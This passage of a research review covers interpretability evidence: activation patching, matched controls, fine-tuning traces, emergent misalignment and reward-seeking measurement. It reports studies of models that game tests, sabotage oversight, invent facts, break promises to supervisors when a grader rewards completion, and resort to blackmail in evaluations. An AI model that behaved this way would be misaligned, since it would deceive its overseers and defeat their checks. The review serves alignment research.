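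Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They helped develop the search method, and point out that the 46.7% reduction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. A small shift in probability can look large on this scale. For example, going from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the figure still matters because several components contribute to the answer, and three with that effect would change it. Both points apply to fraction explained, so a team should report changed answers alongside any continuous score. Wu and colleagues also object that, in a second experiment, on factual knowledge, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

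Their main argument is that the check for illusions can reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit does carry the signal. But removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. This calculation keeps the vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives the full 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this tiny network.

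A team can compare patching one direction with patching the whole component without settling this dispute. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the layer that contains it has none, either the rest of the layer normally cancels the direction's effect or the patch has activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In both cases, the team hasn't found what fine-tuning relied on. Deriving the direction from the activations is also safer than searching for one that produces the desired behavior.

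Makelov and colleagues cite earlier research in which normally inactive backup components took over when researchers disabled the component that usually did the job. Undoing a change in the tuned model might therefore leave the new behavior intact, even though the change normally causes it. To check for this, a team can measure the effect again while holding later components at their pre-intervention values so that they can't compensate.

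Several explanations can fit the same results equally well. Wu and colleagues note that a program computing x − x + x can be said to copy its input in two ways, and no experiment on its output will favor one description over the other. The sycophancy example has the same problem. Fraction explained can't show whether a transferred direction represents "the evidence is against this user" or "ignore this user", so the team still needs prompts on which the two interpretations predict different answers.

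### A control for the particular claim

Beating a random direction is a weak test, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect on any given answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that each claim needs a control designed for it, and shows how much the choice of control can matter.

Eftekharizadeh investigated whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a statement that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the statement, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that represented which option the expert had picked and tested whether changing it altered the explanation.

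In one model, most of the apparent evidence came from the procedure used to fit the direction. The direction predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction with matching geometry in all three repetitions. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded the expert's choice and fitted a new direction by the same procedure, changing the new direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect, even though it contained no information about the choice. The procedure probably tends to find directions to which the model is sensitive, whatever the labels are.

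The proposed standard is to count only the excess over such a control:

specific effect = effect of the proposed intervention − effect of the matched control

The control should go through the same steps as the real intervention but lack the information that the claim is about. Eftekharizadeh matches a control to each common kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
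| A few components account for most of an effect | Those components matter for any text | Other components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Activations from one run change the output of another | Any foreign activation would do so | Activations from a run in which the variable has a different value, and from a neutral run |
| Changing a direction that predicts a variable changes the output | The model is sensitive to many directions found this way | A direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels |

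Researchers should also measure how far each intervention moves the activations. Two directions of the same length can move them by different distances, because the distance depends on how much the activations differ along each direction. In a fourth model, one result passed its control, but the real and control edits differed in size, so Eftekharizadeh reported that weakness alongside the result. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer before looking at any intervention results and analyzed the final test data only once, because trying layers until one works would defeat the purpose of the control.

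To meet this standard, the toxicity experiments would need to patch an equally large set of neurons chosen with a probe trained on scrambled labels. If patching those neurons also reproduced most of DPO's effect, the original neurons' relation to toxicity would explain little of it. Failing this control would not prove the proposed mechanism wrong, because the model might use the same information at another layer or in a form that the intervention missed. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as showing only that the causal claim is "not established".

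## Can geometry tell apart models that behave alike for different reasons?

An intervention can show that part of a model affects its answers, but the result may still fit two interpretations of what that part does. A team can also test its geometric measure on models whose reasons it already knows. If the measure can't distinguish a model trained to weigh evidence from one trained to ignore its users, it can't show which kind of model an anti-sycophancy method has produced.

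Models that behave alike for different reasons come from *matched control runs*, which are second fine-tuning runs that reach the same behavior by a different known route. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts and shifted activations differently, but they can't serve as matched controls because nobody knew in advance what reasons a model would learn from either method.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a more suitable pair of models, although it compares them only by behavior. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these tastes by affordability, and the second's by a fondness for American culture. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed these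 preferences. On other subjects, the first copy favored cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Asking these models about cheese won't reveal their reasons, but their activations might. However, the second model was trained on many documents about America, which could leave traces in its activations even if they didn't influence its choice of cheese. Li and colleagues also trained copies on the documents without the cheese conversations. Any geometry that appears equally strongly in those copies comes from the documents alone.

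### A design for the sycophancy example

Suppose a team's method reduces the share of mistaken users that a model gives in to from 60% to 20%. The team fine-tunes three more copies of the original model:

- **Weighing evidence.** The training examples include users who are wrong and offer no support, and users who correct the model with sound evidence. The target answer changes only for the second group.
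- **Ignoring opinions.** The target is always the model's original answer, even when the user has sound evidence against it.
- **Recognizing the format.** The target answer resists mistaken users in the test's template but gives in to them everywhere else.

The team stops each run when the model gives in to 20% of mistaken users on the usual test. The team then uses prompts with sound evidence and prompts in unfamiliar formats to check that each copy learned the intended lesson.

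Next, the team measures activations at a middle layer, at the end of the user's message. To prevent the geometry from merely reflecting the answers, it uses prompts that all the models answer correctly. In some of these the user states the correct answer with sound evidence, in some the user states it without evidence, and in the rest the user gives no opinion. A simple set of predictions for how the distances change from the original model would be:

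| What the model learned | Between sound evidence and none | Between an opinion and none, familiar format | Between an opinion and none, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| To weigh the evidence | Grows | Little change | Little change |
| To ignore any stated opinion | Little change or shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| To recognize the test format | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |

These predictions could be wrong, because a model that ignores opinions may still represent them fully. The team would learn this from the control runs before applying the measure to its own model.

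They also replace the guessed probabilities of the earlier Bayesian example with measured ones. Suppose the evidence-weighing runs multiply the first distance by 1.4 on average, the opinion-ignoring runs multiply it by 1.1, and the team's own model multiplies it by 1.3. If repeated runs of each kind follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the team's model is 1 standard deviation from the first average and 2 from the second:

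likelihood ratio = exp(−1²/2) / exp(−2²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

Belief that the model weighs evidence would rise from 0.50 to 0.82. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio would be only 1.18 and belief would rise to 0.54. The team therefore needs several random seeds for each route, since a single pair of models is not enough to estimate this spread.

Each route also needs at least two datasets, perhaps one about medicine and one about history, so that the team can choose its measure on the medical runs and test it on the history runs. Otherwise the measure may only detect which dataset a model was trained on, since activations can reveal this very well.

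### Activation differences reveal the subject of training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, and six to play a game in which they hid a word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

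They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference at the middle layer:

δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

They then turned this vector into readable text in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that repeats words and recorded which words the model predicted next. Second, they added it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. Steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake.

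Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent received no hints about the subject, but in some conditions it could send prompts to both models. A second AI model graded the description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true purpose. Agents without the activation results saw ordinary answers from the models instead.

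| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the activation results and no questions than with 50 questions and no activation results. But a grade of 2 required it to identify only the general topic for the false-fact models, and either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad for the bad-advice models. The activations usually revealed the subject of training, but much less often its details.

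Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected the models. In three models, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. This worsened the models' predictions of their fine-tuning text much more than replacing control directions did. On ordinary text, two of the three models' predictions improved. These results support their explanation that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always predicting words about baking with higher probability.

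That explanation also limits what the result implies for ordinary training. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces. When the numbers were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. General chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

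Another problem with the sycophancy example is that all three control runs use conversations about opinions and mistakes, so they might all leave a readable trace of that subject regardless of what the model learned. The model with a preference for cats is an encouraging exception, because the agent identified the preference even though the training data contained only numbers, but it was the only model of its kind in the study.

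Yoshida and colleagues studied more realistic models, 213 publicly shared fine-tunes that mostly had nothing to do with safety research. They trained an add-on module to report how each model's safety had changed in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime. It worked on models and categories absent from its training data, and a version that processed activation differences separately generally did better. But the module was trained on benchmark results, so it predicts a change in behavior and not the reason for it.

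### A persona behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

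To find out why narrow training had such broad effects, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models and 44 test prompts. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

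Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They conclude that narrow training on bad answers can strengthen a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text, along with that character's other habits.

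Wang and colleagues also describe a related experiment by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned. Ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better, which suggests that the direction was not specific to one training run.

These interventions strongly support the persona account but don't prove it, because subtracting a feature for villainous speech might suppress malicious answers whatever their cause. Wang and colleagues also selected the features for their effect on misalignment. Running the same search on models tuned on good advice would show how often it finds ten equally powerful features by chance.

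The same study contains some of the best evidence that geometry can distinguish models with identical scores. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Another GPT-4o model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by altering the tests. This model and a comparison model trained on honest solutions also scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating model than in the honest one. In other evaluations, the cheating model more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, removed safety oversight, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

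The feature was a useful warning, but it didn't explain all of this behavior. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but didn't increase false claims about tools. A separate feature, active in conversations where one character deceives another, did increase those claims.

Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it, using secure code in one run and good health advice in another. Misalignment fell to 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so they suggest that this training suppressed the broad misbehavior without undoing its source. Comparing the two retrained models' activations on prompts unrelated to code would show whether geometry can be used to detect that difference.

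### A new persona or lost safety training?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes a different cause: training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training and lets the base model's behavior return. Its evidence comes from three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model trained further on insecure code.

At each layer, Giordani defined an "alignment direction" as

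v = average activation of the instruction-tuned model − average activation of the base model

using the first 64 tokens of insecure-code answers. In the early layers, the misaligned model's position along v was close to the instruction-tuned model's. In deeper layers, it moved toward the base model's.

A model's position along one direction can't show that it has returned to an earlier state. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the base model is at (0, 0), the instruction-tuned model at (10, 0) and the misaligned model at (6, 12). Along v, the horizontal axis in this example, the misaligned model appears to have gone 40% of the way back to the base model. But it is farther from the base model than the instruction-tuned model is (13.4 units versus 10), because it moved mostly perpendicular to v. A newly strengthened persona could produce that pattern.

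The drift could also reflect the misaligned model's greater readiness to write insecure code, since Giordani measured it on the kind of text that the model had learned to produce. Betley and colleagues trained models that could serve as a control, using the same insecure answers but prompts that gave a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so if they drift just as far toward the base model, the drift doesn't explain misalignment.

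Giordani also used those prompts to compare the weight changes that each dataset would push the instruction-tuned model toward. Examples from different datasets often pushed in unrelated or opposite directions, which Giordani interprets as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind the code. But Giordani mean-centered the vectors, which can make similar vectors look opposed. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If Giordani centered on the average of both datasets, any consistent difference between them would look like opposition.

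Giordani acknowledges that the gradients alone do not definitively prove a cause. The main experiments include no steering or ablation, so the case for erosion depends on geometry that several mechanisms could produce.

Wang and colleagues tested one form of the erosion account more directly by repeating their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment before it was trained on bad advice, mostly because of a few narrow problems. That training made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation. But the model had received other training after pretraining, and some of that might have eroded. Under reinforcement learning, models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, so safety training may offer some protection.

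### Equal accuracy, different geometry

An earlier comparison shows that a difference in geometry is little evidence of a model's reasons unless someone has established a link between the two. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compared two ways to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The first was in-context learning, which puts five solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The second was fine-tuning, adjusted to reach a similar accuracy.

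The researchers analyzed activations at the last prompt token for 9,181 questions in 57 subjects. They identified clusters of nearby activations and measured how well these matched the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, including five examples in the prompt raised the index from below 0.27 to 0.82. In the fine-tuned model, the subjects were more mixed in the early layers, but the answers A, B, C and D formed clearer clusters in the later layers.

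The two methods therefore produced different internal organization at similar accuracy. This difference doesn't show that the model given examples answered from an understanding of the subject while the fine-tuned one learned only to pick letters. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a set with five for each subject, so prompts on the same subject probably shared much of their text, which could explain some of the early clustering. The fine-tuned model's late clusters may only reflect more confident answers. Deciding which model had the better reasons would require questions on which subject knowledge and a shortcut lead to different answers.

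### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Behavioral experiments can distinguish between two reasons for a behavior by creating a situation where those reasons conflict. A model trained by reinforcement learning may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the model behaves the same way in both cases.

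Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

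grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite

In each copy, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. Otherwise, a model told only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. Putting the preferences in the prompt would also be unreliable, because models can recognize the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote the code that users preferred.

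Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasons they knew, as the sycophancy design would. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over the user when the two conflicted. The untrained model favored the grader more strongly, so the method detected the effect of the training on these tasks but failed to identify the target.

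They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

The most important result concerns checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other honesty:

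| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. In the coding-style experiments, conflicts involving the grader produced a clear increase over training, while conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law produced comparatively small changes. If later checkpoints were simply absorbing the documents better, that should have affected all of these conflicts.

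Fine-tuning on the documents could change a model in unintended ways, and models did not always recall the documents when working on a task. A gap near zero could therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't influence it. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run.

Internal measurements can support this kind of result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It notes that this measures awareness, not reward-seeking.

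### Testing in unlike situations

A simpler approach is to test a model in situations far from its training examples, where a shortcut is likely to fail. Besides the experiments in the first section, Kutasov and colleagues report an example from production models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like Anthropic's blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

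They also found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behavior apparently depended on the character it had learned to play. Changing only the name revealed this dependence, which a measurement on the original prompts might have missed.

Geometry can help with the difficult task of choosing which situations unlike the fine-tuning data to test. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their feature search without the misalignment test, using only prompts from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activity rose most. If a team fine-tuned a model on car-maintenance advice and found those features on its list, it would have good reason to test the model on other topics.
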